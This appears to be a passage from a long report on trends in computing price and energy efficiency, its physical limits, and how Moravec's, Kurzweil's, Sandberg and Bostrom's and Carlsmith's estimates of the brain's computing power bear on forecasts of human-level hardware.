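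The choice of drift matters more than the starting price. At the slower rate that AI Impacts found for the years since 2010, memory would become five times cheaper in ten years, rather than 90 times. Farmer and Lafond's forecasts had the smallest errors when they used the longest records, which favours the long-run rate. DRAM prices are also so noisy that eight years of data cannot firmly establish that the drift has changed. But DRAM's capacitors are hard to shrink, which is a physical reason to expect the slower rate to last.

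### Energy efficiency

Past prices cannot show when a physical limit will stop a trend. For processors, the best-studied limit is the energy each operation needs. The history of energy efficiency is also a useful guide, because it has improved at measurable exponential rates since the first electronic computers.

Jonathan Koomey and colleagues reported in 2011 that the number of computations per joule had doubled every 1.6 years since the start of the computer age, a trend now called Koomey's law. Koomey examined the data after 2000 separately in *Our latest on energy efficiency of computing over time* and found that the doubling time had lengthened to 2.6 years. He attributes the slowdown to the end of Dennard scaling. These figures are for machines at full speed. Ordinary computers spend most of their time idle, and Koomey and Sam Naffziger of the chipmaker AMD found that efficiency in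 typical use improved faster between 2008 and 2016.

Later studies have found that energy efficiency doubles every two to three years. Prieto, Prieto and Escobar (2024), in *Evolution of computing energy efficiency*, found a doubling time of 2.29 years for supercomputers from 2008 to 2023. Speed doubled faster, every 1.85 years, so the machines' power consumption rose by about 7% a year. *Trends in AI Supercomputers* (2025) found that the efficiency of leading AI supercomputers grew 1.34-fold a year from 2019 to 2025, doubling every 2.4 years, mainly because their owners installed newer chips. Epoch AI's *Leading ML hardware becomes 40% more energy-efficient each year* (2024) gives a doubling time of two years for the chips themselves.

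Some researchers think energy efficiency has begun to level off. *Analysis of the carbon footprint of HPC* (2025) reports that the most efficient supercomputer improved from 4.5 to 65.4 billion FLOP/s per watt between 2013 and 2023, but that the last few rankings showed little gain. Efficiency in such rankings rises in steps as new chips appear, so a pause of a year or two is weak evidence of a plateau. Epoch AI's *AI energy use*, updated in 2026, still estimates that the energy efficiency of AI hardware improves by roughly 40% a year.

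### The remaining room for improvement

Erasing one bit of information releases at least *kT* ln 2 of heat, where *k* is Boltzmann's constant and *T* is the absolute temperature. Rolf Landauer derived this limit in 1961. At room temperature it is about 3 × 10⁻²¹ joules. A practical transistor needs perhaps 10 to 100 times as much to hold its state reliably against random thermal motion, and the wires between transistors need energy too.

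Ho, Erdil and Besiroglu (2023), in *Limits to the Energy Efficiency of CMOS Microprocessors*, estimated how efficient conventional chips could become once these costs are included. CMOS is the transistor technology in nearly all current processors. Their formula for the energy of one operation has a part for transistors and a part for wires:

energy = *Q* × *N* + *C* × *L* × *N* × *V*²

*Q* is the energy to switch one transistor, *N* is the number of transistors switched per operation, *C* is the capacitance of the wire per unit length, *L* is the length of wire per transistor, and *V* is the voltage. Ho and colleagues assumed that each switch also charges one wire. For a simple 4-bit multiplication, they put *N* between 30 and 3,000. The table gives their ranges for the other quantities.

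| Quantity | Current chips | Range at the limit |
|---|---|---|
| Energy per switch | 10⁻¹⁶ to 10⁻¹³ joules | 3 × 10⁻²⁰ to 10⁻¹⁸ joules |
| Wire capacitance per centimetre | 2 picofarads | 0.2 to 2 picofarads |
| Wire length per transistor | about 240 nanometres | 12.5 to 190 nanometres |
| Voltage | about 0.7 volts | 0.1 to 0.6 volts |

Wires are harder to improve than transistors. Shrinking a transistor reduces the energy it uses, but the capacitance of a centimetre of wire stayed at about 2 picofarads from 2007 to 2022. Making a wire thinner also raises its resistance, which delays signals. Lowering the voltage would help, because energy use is proportional to the square of the voltage. A reduction from 0.7 to 0.2 volts would cut energy use by a factor of 12. But in circuit simulations that Ho and colleagues cite, the growing loss from leakage outweighs the saving below about 0.2 volts.

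Ho and colleagues drew random values from these ranges and obtained a central estimate of 4.7 × 10¹⁵ four-bit operations per joule. They assumed that the energy of an operation rises with the square of its number of bits, so this is equivalent to 2.9 × 10¹⁴ 16-bit operations per joule, about 207 times the efficiency of an H100. One standard deviation in either direction gives a range of roughly 40 to 1,000 times the H100's efficiency.

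At the measured doubling times of 2.0 to 2.7 years, a 207-fold improvement would take 15 to 21 years from 2023, which puts the limit between about 2038 and 2044. This assumes a constant rate of progress, although progress would more likely slow as it approached the limit.

The assumption about bits has a large effect. At its peak speed and rated power, Nvidia's newer B300 chip performs 1.3 × 10¹³ 4-bit operations per joule, and the 4-bit limit is 370 times higher. In practice, halving the number of bits has roughly doubled or tripled a chip's speed, not quadrupled it.

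Other parts of the estimate are optimistic. The lower limit for wire length covers only the wires inside an arithmetic unit, but real programs also fetch data from memory. According to figures that Ho and colleagues collected, a 16-bit operation takes about 0.15 picojoules (trillionths of a joule), and reading one bit from DRAM takes about 5 picojoules. Fetching a 16-bit number therefore uses more than 500 times as much energy as the operation.

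Published estimates of the limit differ widely. *Neuromorphic Computing for Low-Power Artificial Intelligence* (2026) puts the minimum for CMOS at around 100 femtojoules (thousandths of a picojoule) per operation and cites Ho and colleagues as one of its two sources. Their work does not support that figure, because their central estimate for a 16-bit operation is 3.4 femtojoules, about 30 times lower. If the minimum were 100 femtojoules, chips could improve on the H100 only sevenfold and would reach the limit before 2030.

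### What electricity and factories cost

A limit on energy efficiency also limits how much computing a dollar can buy, however cheap chips become. Ho and colleagues calculate that the electricity to run a $30,000 H100 for five years costs about $3,000 at 10 cents per kilowatt-hour. If chips were free and reached the central estimate of the efficiency limit, a dollar of electricity would pay for about 10²² 16-bit operations. That is roughly 2,200 times what a dollar spent on an H100 and its electricity buys at peak speed. Performance per dollar would reach that ceiling after 19 years of growth at 49% a year. Halving the price of electricity would double the ceiling.

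The total amount of computing could grow much further than computing per dollar. *GATE* (2025), an economic model of AI automation, combines Ho and colleagues' limit with the assumption that computing could use at most 1% of the energy the Earth radiates. Together these give a ceiling of 2 × 10³⁸ operations a year, about four trillion times the largest AI training run at the time.

The price of chips may stop falling well before energy becomes the main constraint. The industry's 2022 roadmap projected that the spacing between transistor gates would shrink only from 48 to 38 nanometres by 2037. If the spacing shrank equally in both directions, 1.6 times as many transistors would fit in the same area after 15 years, whereas Moore's law would double the number every two years.

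Meanwhile, the price of a new chip factory doubles about every four years, according to Rock's law, an industry rule of thumb. Higher output can spread that cost over more silicon, but if the cost of processing a given area rose by 3.4% a year, it would cancel the whole 1.6-fold gain by 2037. Transistors would then stop getting cheaper even though they were still shrinking. Chipmakers also need growing sales to justify each new factory, so weaker demand could slow technical progress, as Wright's law implies.

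### Ways around the limits

Designers can get more from each transistor by specialising. Ho and colleagues calculate that an H100 has about 148,000 transistors for every 16-bit operation it completes per clock cycle, while a bare 16-bit multiplier might need about 4,800. Even if only a third of the chip's transistors serve 16-bit arithmetic, that is still about ten times the minimum. The rest handle control and other tasks. A chip that does fewer kinds of work can share its control circuits among more arithmetic units, but it becomes useless if the preferred algorithms change. Ho and colleagues' estimate of the limit already assumes very low overheads, so specialisation helps chips approach that limit but doesn't raise it.

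*Solving the compute crisis with physics-based ASICs* (2025) proposes a more radical kind of specialisation. It argues that general-purpose designs spend much of their energy making physical components behave like ideal digital switches, and that a chip could instead calculate using the natural behaviour of its components. Such chips would suit only problems that match their physics.

Lower precision has already brought large gains, on top of steady growth in speed at fixed precision, which Epoch AI estimates at 36% a year for 16-bit numbers. The central estimate of the energy limit already assumes 4-bit arithmetic, so lower precision can add little more.

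Stacking circuits in layers saves energy by shortening the wires between them and fits more transistors into the same space, but it does not necessarily make the transistors cheaper. Flash makers cut costs by stacking because they can etch through many layers at once. Stacked processors and high-bandwidth memory consist of separately made chips, so each extra layer adds its own manufacturing cost, much as each extra platter does in a hard disk. Stacked processors are also harder to cool.

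New devices could avoid some of these limits. Landauer's limit applies only to operations that erase information, and reversible circuits, which recover most of the energy stored in their transistors, could in principle use less. Ho and colleagues exclude such circuits, along with optical and analogue computing, because they would require a fundamental redesign. *Predictive first-principles simulations for co-designing next-generation energy-efficient AI systems* (2026) estimates that devices beyond digital CMOS could use 1 to 100 femtojoules per operation, 100 to 10,000 times less than whole systems now use. Ho and colleagues' limit for conventional chips lies in the same range, so new devices may improve much less on the best possible conventional chips than on today's systems.

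## Moravec's and Kurzweil's forecasts of a brain-equivalent computer for $1,000

Hans Moravec and Ray Kurzweil extrapolated the price trend of computing to predict when a $1,000 machine would match the computing power of a human brain. Each forecast depends on an estimate of the brain's computing power and a growth rate for computing per dollar, so an error in either changes the predicted date. Both also argued that human-level ability would follow once the hardware was cheap, a separate claim that is much harder to test.

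### From the retina to the whole brain

Neurons do not execute instructions, so nobody can count a brain's operations directly. In *When will computer hardware match the human brain?*, Moravec (1998) looked for nervous tissue whose work a computer program could already do. He chose the retina, the layer of nerve cells at the back of the eye. Its 100 million neurons detect edges and movement, and a million nerve fibres carry the results to the brain, each for its own patch of the image. He estimated that the retina processes about ten images a second.

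Programs that gave robots vision needed about 100 instructions to detect an edge or a movement at one point. The calculation is then:

1 million points × 100 instructions × 10 images a second = 1 billion instructions a second, or 1,000 MIPS

Moravec estimated that the brain, with a volume of 1,500 cubic centimetres, is about 100,000 times as large as the retina. Multiplying his figure of 1,000 MIPS for the retina by 100,000 gives 100 million MIPS, or 10¹⁴ instructions a second, for the whole brain.

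The factor of 100,000 is high. Moravec describes the retina as less than a centimetre square and half a millimetre thick, so its volume could be as much as 0.05 cubic centimetres. The brain would then be only 30,000 times as large, and the estimate would fall to 3 × 10¹³.

Scaling by volume was also controversial. In *Peer Commentary on Moravec's Paper* (1998), Anders Sandberg objected that the retina is unusually regular and highly optimised, and that neurons would be a better basis for comparison. By his count, the brain has 1,000 to 10,000 times as many neurons as the retina. He concluded that Moravec's figure might be ten to 100 times too small, but his ratio is smaller than Moravec's and so gives a lower estimate for the brain (10¹² to 10¹³). Sandberg's other calculation, based on the signals that pass between groups of neurons, did give a higher figure of 10¹⁶.

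Moravec replied that evolution can make two small neurons as easily as one large one, so computing power should depend on the volume of tissue. He accepted that the retina might be atypical because it has to be thin and transparent. Those constraints could have caused it to evolve with more computation packed in than usual, or kept a better design from evolving.

Moravec's figure allows each of the brain's 100 billion neurons only 1,000 instructions a second. That is probably too few to simulate a neuron, which can fire 1,000 precisely timed pulses in a second. He meant the estimate for efficient programs that reproduce what groups of about a thousand neurons do together. According to his later essay *ripples and puddles*, the estimate assumes emulation at the scale of the retina's edge detectors.

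A critique on Serendip Studio, a science-education website, argues that Moravec counted only one of the retina's many tasks. Its own estimate of 10¹⁸ MIPS for the brain rests on a guess that each of 10¹² neurons performs a million instructions a second. But the product is 10¹⁸ instructions a second, or 10¹² MIPS, so the estimate exceeds Moravec's by a factor of 10,000 instead of 10 billion.

Moravec used chess to check his estimate of the brain's computing power. Deep Blue, the IBM computer that beat Garry Kasparov in 1997, examined 200 million positions a second, and an ordinary computer needed about 16,000 instructions per position. Deep Blue was therefore equivalent at chess to an ordinary computer running at about 3 million MIPS, a thirtieth of his estimate for the brain. He thought it plausible that Kasparov could apply a thirtieth of his brain's power to chess. However, he had no independent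 evidence for that fraction, and assuming a thousandth instead would have given a brain estimate 30 times larger.

For memory, Moravec assumed one byte for each of the brain's 100 trillion synapses, the connections between neurons. That comes to 100 million megabytes, or 100 terabytes. It also fits the ratio he saw throughout the history of computing, about one megabyte of memory for each MIPS.

### Moravec's changing estimates and dates

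The 1998 figure was Moravec's third. In *Robot Predictions Evolution*, Moravec (2004) recalls that in the early 1970s he compared the switching operations in brains and computers and arrived at a figure of 10¹² operations a second. In 1974 he thought that an Apollo-scale project could reach this in ten years by connecting a million microprocessors.

Moravec's book *Mind Children* (1988) introduced the retina as a basis for estimating the brain's computing power. He scaled up from the retina to the whole brain by the number of neurons, which gave 10¹³ operations a second. In *The Universal Robot*, Moravec (1991) equated this speed with that of 10,000 Cray 2 supercomputers. In the 1988 book, he expected $10 million supercomputers to reach it before 2010 and $1,000 personal computers to reach it by 2030. A supercomputer reached it early, in 2004, when Virginia Tech connected 1,100 Macintosh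 computers for about $6 million and measured over 10¹³ operations a second.

In the 1990s, Moravec began basing his estimate of the computing power needed to match the brain on volume instead of neurons, which made the estimate ten times larger. His forecast date for a $1,000 machine hardly changed, because new data showed that computing prices had been falling faster. He now expected suitable machines in the 2020s, and home computers with that much power before 2030.

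Moravec's figures imply that $1,000 would buy a brain-equivalent computer sometime between 2017 and 2030. In 1990, $1,000 bought 1 MIPS, so reaching 100 million MIPS would take 26.6 doublings. That would happen by 2030 if computing per dollar doubled every 18 months, the pace he gave for the 1980s, or by 2017 if it doubled every year, the pace he thought it had reached by the late 1990s.

Moravec expected the pace of progress to hold because engineers had wrongly predicted its end before. In the mid-1970s they warned that heat, radiation and stray atoms would soon ruin smaller circuits, but the industry solved each problem once it had enough reason to spend the money. Moravec also expected new devices that exploit quantum effects to start replacing ordinary transistors within about a decade, but they did not.

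### Kurzweil's curve

In *The future of accelerating intelligence*, Kurzweil (2002) describes plotting 49 computing devices from the previous century. The devices used five successive technologies: electromechanical calculators, relays, vacuum tubes, transistors and integrated circuits. He concluded that Moore's law was only the latest phase of a much older trend.

Kurzweil also claimed that the growth rate was rising. In *Merging of Mind and Machine*, published in Scientific American, he put the doubling time of computing speed per dollar at three years for the period from 1910 to 1950, two years from then until 1966, and only one year by the time of the article.

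*The Law of Accelerating Returns Revisited* (2005), the appendix to Kurzweil's book *The Singularity Is Near*, fits a formula to the data. If *S* is the number of calculations per second that $1,000 buys,

log₁₀ *S* = 6.00 × 3.40^((year − 1900)/100) − 11.00

Because the right-hand side has the year in an exponent, rather than multiplied by a constant as in an ordinary exponential trend, the growth rate rises by a factor of 3.4 each century. The formula gives 2.5 billion calculations a second for 2000 and 10¹⁶ for 2023.

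Kurzweil derives this shape from a simple model in which computing power is proportional to the world's knowledge of how to build computers, and that knowledge grows at a rate proportional to computing power. These assumptions alone produce ordinary exponential growth. If the rate of knowledge growth is also proportional to the resources people devote to computing, and those resources grow exponentially, the growth rate of computing power rises exponentially.

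The fitted curve does not agree well with this explanation. In the model, the growth rate of computing power is proportional to resources, so the formula implies that resources grew by only 1.2% a year, or 3.4-fold in a century. Kurzweil put spending on computation at about a trillion dollars a year in 2005, surely far more than 3.4 times its level in 1905. If resources grew much faster than the growth rate did, each improvement must have needed more effort than the last, an effect the model leaves out.

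Kurzweil's estimate for the brain is higher than Moravec's. *The Age of Spiritual Machines* (1999) multiplied 100 billion neurons by 1,000 connections each and 200 calculations a second per connection, for a total of 2 × 10¹⁶ calculations a second. The publisher's description of the book, reproduced by Book Excerptise, predicts that computers will overtake the brain in memory and computing ability by 2020.

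In the appendix to his 2005 book, Kurzweil estimates that simulating what each region of the brain does would take 10¹⁶ calculations per second, and forecasts that a computer this fast would cost $1,000 around 2023. The same power would cost one cent around 2037, and by about 2049, $1,000 would buy the capacity of 10 billion brains. Fourmilab's review of the book gives the date for the $1,000 computer as about 2020.

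Simulating the important behaviour of every neuron and connection would require 10¹⁹ calculations a second, according to the appendix. Under its formula, $1,000 would buy that much computing power in about 2031.

*The Singularity is Nearer* (2024), Kurzweil's third book on the subject, no longer shows growth accelerating. It plots the best price-performance from 1939 to 2023 as a roughly straight line on a logarithmic scale, which means a roughly constant growth rate. Kurzweil gives the doubling time as about 16 months and reports that, after inflation, a dollar bought 11,200 times as much computing in 2023 as in 2005. His 2005 formula implies growth of about 220,000 times over the same period, about 20 times what he later reported.

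### What 10¹⁴ and 10¹⁶ operations a second cost

At the end of 2025, Epoch AI's spending-weighted average was 1.4 × 10¹² bit-operations per second per dollar. At that average, chips that could perform 10¹⁴ 16-bit operations a second, or 1.6 × 10¹⁵ bit-operations a second, cost about $1,100.

| Forecast | Operations per second | Date for a $1,000 machine | Cost in chips at the end of 2025 |
|---|---|---|---|
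| Moravec, 1988 | 10¹³ | by 2030 | $110 |
| Moravec, 1998 | 10¹⁴ | 2020s | $1,100 |
| Kurzweil, 1999 | 2 × 10¹⁶ | by 2020 | $230,000 |
| Kurzweil, 2005 | 10¹⁶ | around 2023 | $110,000 |

By this measure, Moravec's 1998 forecast was accurate. Adjusted for inflation, $1,000 in 1998 was equivalent to about $2,000 at the end of 2025, and the average AI chip reached that price for 10¹⁴ operations a second around the beginning of 2025. Kurzweil's forecast was too early. At 49% growth a year, the price of 10¹⁶ operations a second would fall to $1,000 in late 2037. At the 41% growth that Del Sozzo and colleagues found for 16-bit arithmetic, it would reach $1,000 about two years later.

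Most of the difference between the two results comes from the estimates of the brain's computing power. Kurzweil's estimate was 100 times larger than Moravec's 10¹⁴. With Moravec's figure, Kurzweil's formula would have put the $1,000 machine around 2016, about nine years too early.

Epoch AI seems to rate Nvidia's GB300 at its 4-bit speed, which overstates its 16-bit speed by about 50%. Correcting for this raises the average price of 10¹⁴ operations a second to about $1,400. The prices also assume that programs run at peak speed, and they cover only the chip's card or module. If programs reach 40% of peak speed and the rest of the server adds 50% to the price of the chips, the cost is nearly four times higher.

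| Basis of the price | 10¹⁴ operations per second | 10¹⁶ operations per second |
|---|---|---|
| Average AI chip, late 2025 | $1,100 | $110,000 |
| The same, with the GB300 at its 16-bit speed | $1,400 | $140,000 |
| The same, at 40% of peak speed and with a server | $5,300 | $530,000 |
| Google TPU v6e, at production cost | $440 | $44,000 |
| Nvidia RTX 4090 gaming card, 2023 | $480 | $48,000 |

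The last row uses figures from the comments on *Super-Exponential versus Exponential Growth in Compute Price-Performance* (2023), a forum post that defends Kurzweil's curve. The RTX 4090 cost $1,600, and its tensor cores could perform up to 330 trillion 16-bit operations a second. At peak speed, a home computer with this card could therefore exceed Moravec's target years before 2030.

Moravec was counting ordinary instructions, though, and his MIPS figures came from benchmarks of general-purpose processors. A desktop processor with 16 cores, each completing four instructions per clock cycle at 5 billion cycles a second, would run at 320,000 MIPS, about a three-hundredth of his target. Graphics chips do well at the edge detection from which he derived the estimate, because it repeats the same arithmetic at every point of an image. It is less clear how efficiently they could do the work of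 the rest of the brain.

His forecast also fails on memory. At the average DRAM price of $1.90 a gigabit in the third quarter of 2026, his 100 terabytes would cost about $1.5 million. Even at 25 cents a gigabit, the price before the shortage, they would have cost $200,000. Disks would hold the same data for about $1,700 at the October 2025 price, but his rule of one megabyte per MIPS implies that the computer can read all its memory in about a second, and disks are far too slow for that.

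That rule no longer describes AI hardware. An accelerator with 200 gigabytes of memory that performs 10¹⁵ operations a second has one megabyte for every 5,000 MIPS. Moravec noted that specialised machines such as video processors have many MIPS per megabyte, but he expected machines that deal with people to stay near one MIPS per megabyte.

### Is the growth rate rising?

The next table compares measured doubling times with those that Kurzweil's formula implies at the middle of each period. The measured figures up to 2006 are from Nordhaus, and those in the last two rows are from Epoch AI's 2022 and 2026 studies.

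| Period | Doubling time in Kurzweil's formula | Measured doubling time |
|---|---|---|
| 1945–1955 | 2.2 years | 1.5 years |
| 1955–1965 | 2.0 years | 1.6 years |
| 1965–1975 | 1.7 years | 1.9 years |
| 1975–1985 | 1.5 years | 3.2 years |
| 1985–1995 | 1.4 years | 0.9 years |
| 1995–2006 | 1.2 years | 1.1 years |
| 2006–2021 (GPUs, FP32) | 1.0 years | 2.5 years |
| 2023–2025 (AI chips) | 0.9 years | 1.7 years |

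Measured growth sped up in the 1940s, slowed between the 1950s and the early 1980s, and sped up again in the 1980s. Since 2006 it has been well below the rates of the previous two decades. Moravec and Kurzweil wrote during the fastest growth on record, when a curve that bends upwards would have fitted the latest data well. The formula does not account for the later slowdown. For the end of 2025 it predicts about 10¹⁷ calculations a second for $1,000, more than a thousand times what the average AI chip delivered.

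The early part of the curve is doubtful too. Kurzweil estimated that computing per dollar doubled every three years between 1910 and 1950, and Moravec estimated that calculation became a thousand times faster between 1900 and 1940, which is a doubling every four years. Growth was much slower in Nordhaus's prewar data. Those data are weak, but even a threefold error in them would leave a doubling time of more than 20 years. A single break in the trend in the 1940s therefore explains much of the apparent acceleration over the century.

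*Super-Exponential versus Exponential Growth in Compute Price-Performance* argues that short periods of data are misleading because each technology progresses slowly, then quickly, then slowly again. Recent data might therefore capture only the late phase of GPUs before a successor takes over. The paper fits a curve with a doubling time of 0.93 years in 2023 and suggests that performance per dollar could improve about 1,000-fold by 2030, compared with tenfold on an ordinary exponential trend.

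At a steady rate, a thousandfold gain in seven years would mean a sevenfold gain in the first two. Epoch AI's average rose 2.6-fold between the last quarter of 2023 and the last quarter of 2025. A new technology could still restore the older trend, but the curve doesn't show which one or when. A forecaster who relies on the curve is assuming that a suitable technology will arrive on time.

A former chip designer replied to the post with figures from Wikipedia's list of the cheapest hardware. A hundredfold improvement took six years starting in 1997, nine years starting in 2003 and eleven years starting in 2012. AI Impacts could not verify one of the prices in that list, so the exact intervals are uncertain, but the pattern is consistent with the other evidence of a slowdown.

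Kurzweil's 16-month doubling time in the 2024 book is also shorter than most measurements. It equals growth of 68% a year. Among the GPU estimates, only AI Impacts' 67% for 16-bit fused multiply-add comes close, and that series includes the one-time gain from tensor cores. Kurzweil's chart shows the best machine at each date, so a few exceptional products could also have raised his rate.

### From cheap hardware to human ability

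Moravec expected robots' abilities to arrive later than the hardware needed for them. In 1991 he predicted simple household robots by 2010, robots that learn like small mammals in the 2010s, robots about as clever as monkeys in the 2020s, and human-like reasoning between 2030 and 2040. In *Rise of the Robots*, he later predicted that the first machines to rival human intelligence would appear in 2050 and run at 10¹⁴ instructions a second, a speed he expected home computers to have 20 years earlier.

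Moravec's main argument was that the performance of AI programs had followed the speed of the computers available to researchers. A robot could track a white line with 1 MIPS and follow a road with 100. From 1960 to 1990, the best computers became 100,000 times faster, but AI researchers still worked with about 1 MIPS because they had moved from the largest machines to ever cheaper ones. He thought this explained three decades of disappointing results. By 1998 researchers had 500 MIPS, and programs could recognise speech and drive cars across the country.

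The economist Robin Hanson questioned whether these examples were representative. He pointed out that many researchers had avoided vision, speech and chess because those fields needed fast computers. They worked instead on problems they thought were limited by how much a program knew, where faster hardware might not help. Moravec answered that most human intelligence is unconscious and needs both enormous speed and terabytes of accumulated knowledge. Hanson then asked whether gathering that knowledge would also keep pace with hardware, and Moravec conceded that other bottlenecks would appear if a few researchers suddenly received vastly more computing power.

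Moravec used an example to show how much computing power mattered. If 1,000 researchers with ordinary computers could produce human-level AI in 20 years, ten researchers who spent the same budget mostly on supercomputers would have enough computing power after 14 years. He doubted that ten people could do the necessary trial and error in that time. Hanson replied that the example needed an estimate of how discoveries depend on both people and machines. He wrote that if adding researchers never became less effective, the best plan would be to stop all research and hire millions of people on the day the hardware became cheap.

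Wlodzislaw Duch, a computational neuroscientist, objected more generally in the same discussion that speed is necessary but not sufficient, because a machine also needs the right structure. He cited the fifth-generation computer project. Its promoters advertised how many logical inferences their machines would perform each second, but the project achieved little.

Later events support Moravec on one point. In 2024 Kurzweil recalled asking the psychologist Frank Rosenblatt in 1964 why his single-layer neural network failed to recognise letters in a new size or font. Rosenblatt thought adding layers would solve the problem, but he died before he could test the idea. Networks with many layers became practical only in the 2010s, after computing per dollar had risen about 2.8 billion-fold since 1969, by Kurzweil's estimate. Because these networks learn from examples, faster computers can help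 them acquire knowledge, which weakens Hanson's distinction. But they also need training data, and researchers still had to find methods that work.

Moravec underestimated how much buyers would spend on AI hardware. He thought nobody would use a $20 million supercomputer to imitate one person when millions of people were available, so AI would have to wait for cheap machines. David Villa objected that a somewhat larger investment might produce a machine more intelligent than people, which could then improve itself. Moravec replied that too few people saw the need. In the last quarter of 2025, buyers spent about $60 billion on the AI chips in Epoch AI's data.

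Moravec foresaw that training and using a program could require different machines. In his 1998 article, factory computers perhaps 1,000 times as powerful as a robot's own would process the training data, and the manufacturer would copy the results into every robot. The computing power available for $1,000 therefore limits how widely people can use a trained program, but need not determine when someone first creates one.

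The supercomputers of the 2000s are evidence against a close link between hardware and AI ability. IBM's Roadrunner exceeded 10¹⁵ FLOP/s in 2008, ten times Moravec's figure for the brain, and no human-level program followed within a few years. Moravec could reply that its owners used it for physics, not AI. That defence is reasonable, but it means the forecast also depends on research effort and software, which the price curve does not measure.

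Kurzweil expected the software to come partly from studying the brain. According to Fourmilab, his 2005 book predicted that scientists would work out the brain's structure and copy it, and that a machine would pass the Turing test by about 2030. In this test, a judge has to tell from written conversation whether the other party is a person or a computer. In his 2024 book, Kurzweil keeps the date of 2029 but attributes recent progress to large neural networks trained on data.

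Kurzweil's date for the Singularity, when he expects people to multiply their intelligence by merging with AI, has also stayed at 2045. AI Impacts' *Kurzweil, The Singularity is Near* reconstructs the 2005 book's reasoning for that date and finds that it rests largely on projected hardware and a guess at how much machine computation it would take to transform society. One step is a projection that $1,000 will buy about 10¹⁷ calculations a second in the early 2030s. To reach that level by the end of 2031, performance per dollar would have to more than triple every year.

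*Machines of Loving Grace* (2025) criticizes Kurzweil for treating an exponential trend as proof that the Singularity is inevitable. He has kept both dates even though hardware that matches his 2005 estimate of the brain's computing power still costs about 100 times what he forecast for 2023. A machine could still pass his test by 2029, but that would not show that his price curve was right, because the machine could cost more than $1,000 and perform fewer operations than a brain.

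## How the date depends on the estimate of the brain

Moravec and Kurzweil each chose a single figure for the brain's computing power, but two later works give ranges. *Whole Brain Emulation* (Sandberg and Bostrom, 2008) lists what it would take to simulate a brain at different levels of detail. *How Much Computational Power Does It Take to Match the Human Brain?* (Carlsmith, 2020) estimates how much computing would be enough to perform the brain's tasks by any method.

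### Simulating a brain

An emulation is a software model of a particular brain, built from a scan and accurate enough to behave as the original would. Its builders would need to know what the brain's parts are and how they affect each other, but not how they produce thought together.

Sandberg and Bostrom assume that the brain's details stop mattering below some level. This is true of computers, so a program that imitates an old games console can keep track of the console's bits and ignore the voltages in its wires. In turbulent water, however, small eddies keep altering large ones, so there is no level below which the details can be ignored. If the brain is like turbulent water in this respect, emulation is infeasible. Most participants at a 2007 workshop in Oxford thought that an emulation would need levels 4 to 6 in the table below. Two thought less detail would do, and two thought the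 first emulations might have to include proteins. Carlsmith warns that the participants were probably not a representative sample.

The processing requirement is the number of simulated parts, multiplied by the operations per update and the updates per second. Level 3 averages the activity of groups of neurons and has 10¹³ connections between the groups. At one operation per update and 100 updates a second for each connection, it requires 10¹⁵ FLOP/s. Level 5 divides the neurons into 10¹⁵ small compartments. At 1,000 operations per update and 10,000 updates a second for each compartment, it requires 10²² FLOP/s. The dates are the years in which Sandberg and Bostrom expected $1 million to buy enough processing power.

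| Level of detail | FLOP/s | Date, ordinary computers | Date, supercomputers | Memory (terabytes) | Date, memory |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3. Groups of neurons | 10¹⁵ | 2023 | 2008 | 50 | by 2008 |
| 4. Neurons that send spikes | 10¹⁸ | 2042 | 2019 | 8,000 | 2019 |
| 5. Electrical state of each compartment | 10²² | 2068 | 2033 | 10,000 | 2019 |
| 6. Chemical concentrations as well | 10²⁵ | 2087 | 2044 | 1 million | 2029 |
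| 8. States of proteins | 10²⁷ | 2100 | 2052 | 100 million | 2038 |
| 10. Single molecules | 10⁴³ | 2201 | 2111 | 3 × 10¹⁴ | 2069 |

The figure for level 4 seems to contain a mistake, as Carlsmith noticed. It is based on 10¹⁵ connections, ten operations per update and 1,000 updates a second, which multiply to 10¹⁹.

For ordinary computers, Sandberg and Bostrom started from 2.3 million FLOP/s per dollar in 2007 and assumed tenfold growth every 6.4 years. A million dollars bought 2.3 × 10¹² FLOP/s in 2007. Reaching 10¹⁸ FLOP/s at that price takes another 5.6 tenfold increases, or 36 years, which gives 2042.

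The supercomputer dates assume tenfold growth every 3.7 years, or a doubling every 1.1 years. They start from IBM's Roadrunner, which cost about $100 million and exceeded 10¹⁵ FLOP/s in 2008. At that price, $1 million would have bought only 10¹³ FLOP/s, but the dates in the table assume that $1 million bought the whole machine. Correcting this hundredfold error means that every supercomputer date should be about seven years later. Level 4 moves from 2019 to 2026, and level 5 from 2033 to 2041.

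Actual progress has fallen between the two trends. At the end of 2025, $1 million in 2007 dollars bought AI chips with a peak speed of about 1.4 × 10¹⁷ FLOP/s in 16-bit arithmetic. The trend for ordinary computers implied 2 × 10¹⁵, and the corrected supercomputer trend implied 7 × 10¹⁷. The comparison overstates the chips' relative speed, because the roadmap used speeds measured on a benchmark, normally with 64-bit numbers.

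Raising the budget from $1 million to $1 billion brings the dates forward by 19 years for ordinary computers and 11 for supercomputers. Sandberg and Bostrom concluded that human emulation should be possible before the middle of the century if level 5 is detailed enough, but on the trend for ordinary computers, that is true only with the $1 billion budget.

None of these dates accounts for the cost of scanning a brain. Schons's *Building Brains on a Computer* cites a 2023 estimate by the Wellcome Trust, a research charity, for mapping the 70 million neurons in a mouse brain. The images would cost $200–300 million, and paying people to check the traced connections would cost another $7–21 billion. A human brain has more than 1,000 times as many neurons.

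### Why matching the brain's abilities may take less

Carlsmith, a philosopher who wrote his report for the grant-maker Open Philanthropy, defines a task by its inputs and outputs. One of his examples is reading a description of a complex software problem and, within an hour, writing code that solves it. He estimates how many FLOP/s would be enough for a computer to perform any task a human brain can, whatever method the computer uses.

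Simulating a system's parts can take far more computation than reproducing its function. A circuit that multiplies two 16-bit numbers contains about 4,800 transistors. A program that simulated every transistor would carry out thousands of operations to find a product that a processor finds in one operation.

An emulation also has to preserve one person's memories and habits, and it needs a simulated body and surroundings. Sandberg and Bostrom estimate that simulating the body takes about 10¹⁴ FLOP/s and a convincing environment several times that. They treat both as negligible next to the brain, but the two together come close to Carlsmith's best guess for the brain.

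An emulation gets its software from a scan of the brain, while anyone who wants only the brain's abilities has to find suitable software some other way. Carlsmith leaves open how hard that would be. He also stresses that the brain's methods can show that a certain amount of computing is enough, but not that it is the minimum, since a better design might need less.

### Carlsmith's four methods

Carlsmith consulted more than 30 experts and gives most weight to the mechanistic method, which estimates the cost of modelling the signals between brain cells. A neuron sends a signal by firing a spike, a brief electrical pulse that travels to its synapses and raises or lowers the voltage of the neurons on the other side. His calculation for the synapses is:

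10¹⁴ to 10¹⁵ synapses × 0.1 to 1 spikes a second × 1 to 100 operations per spike = 10¹³ to 10¹⁷ FLOP/s

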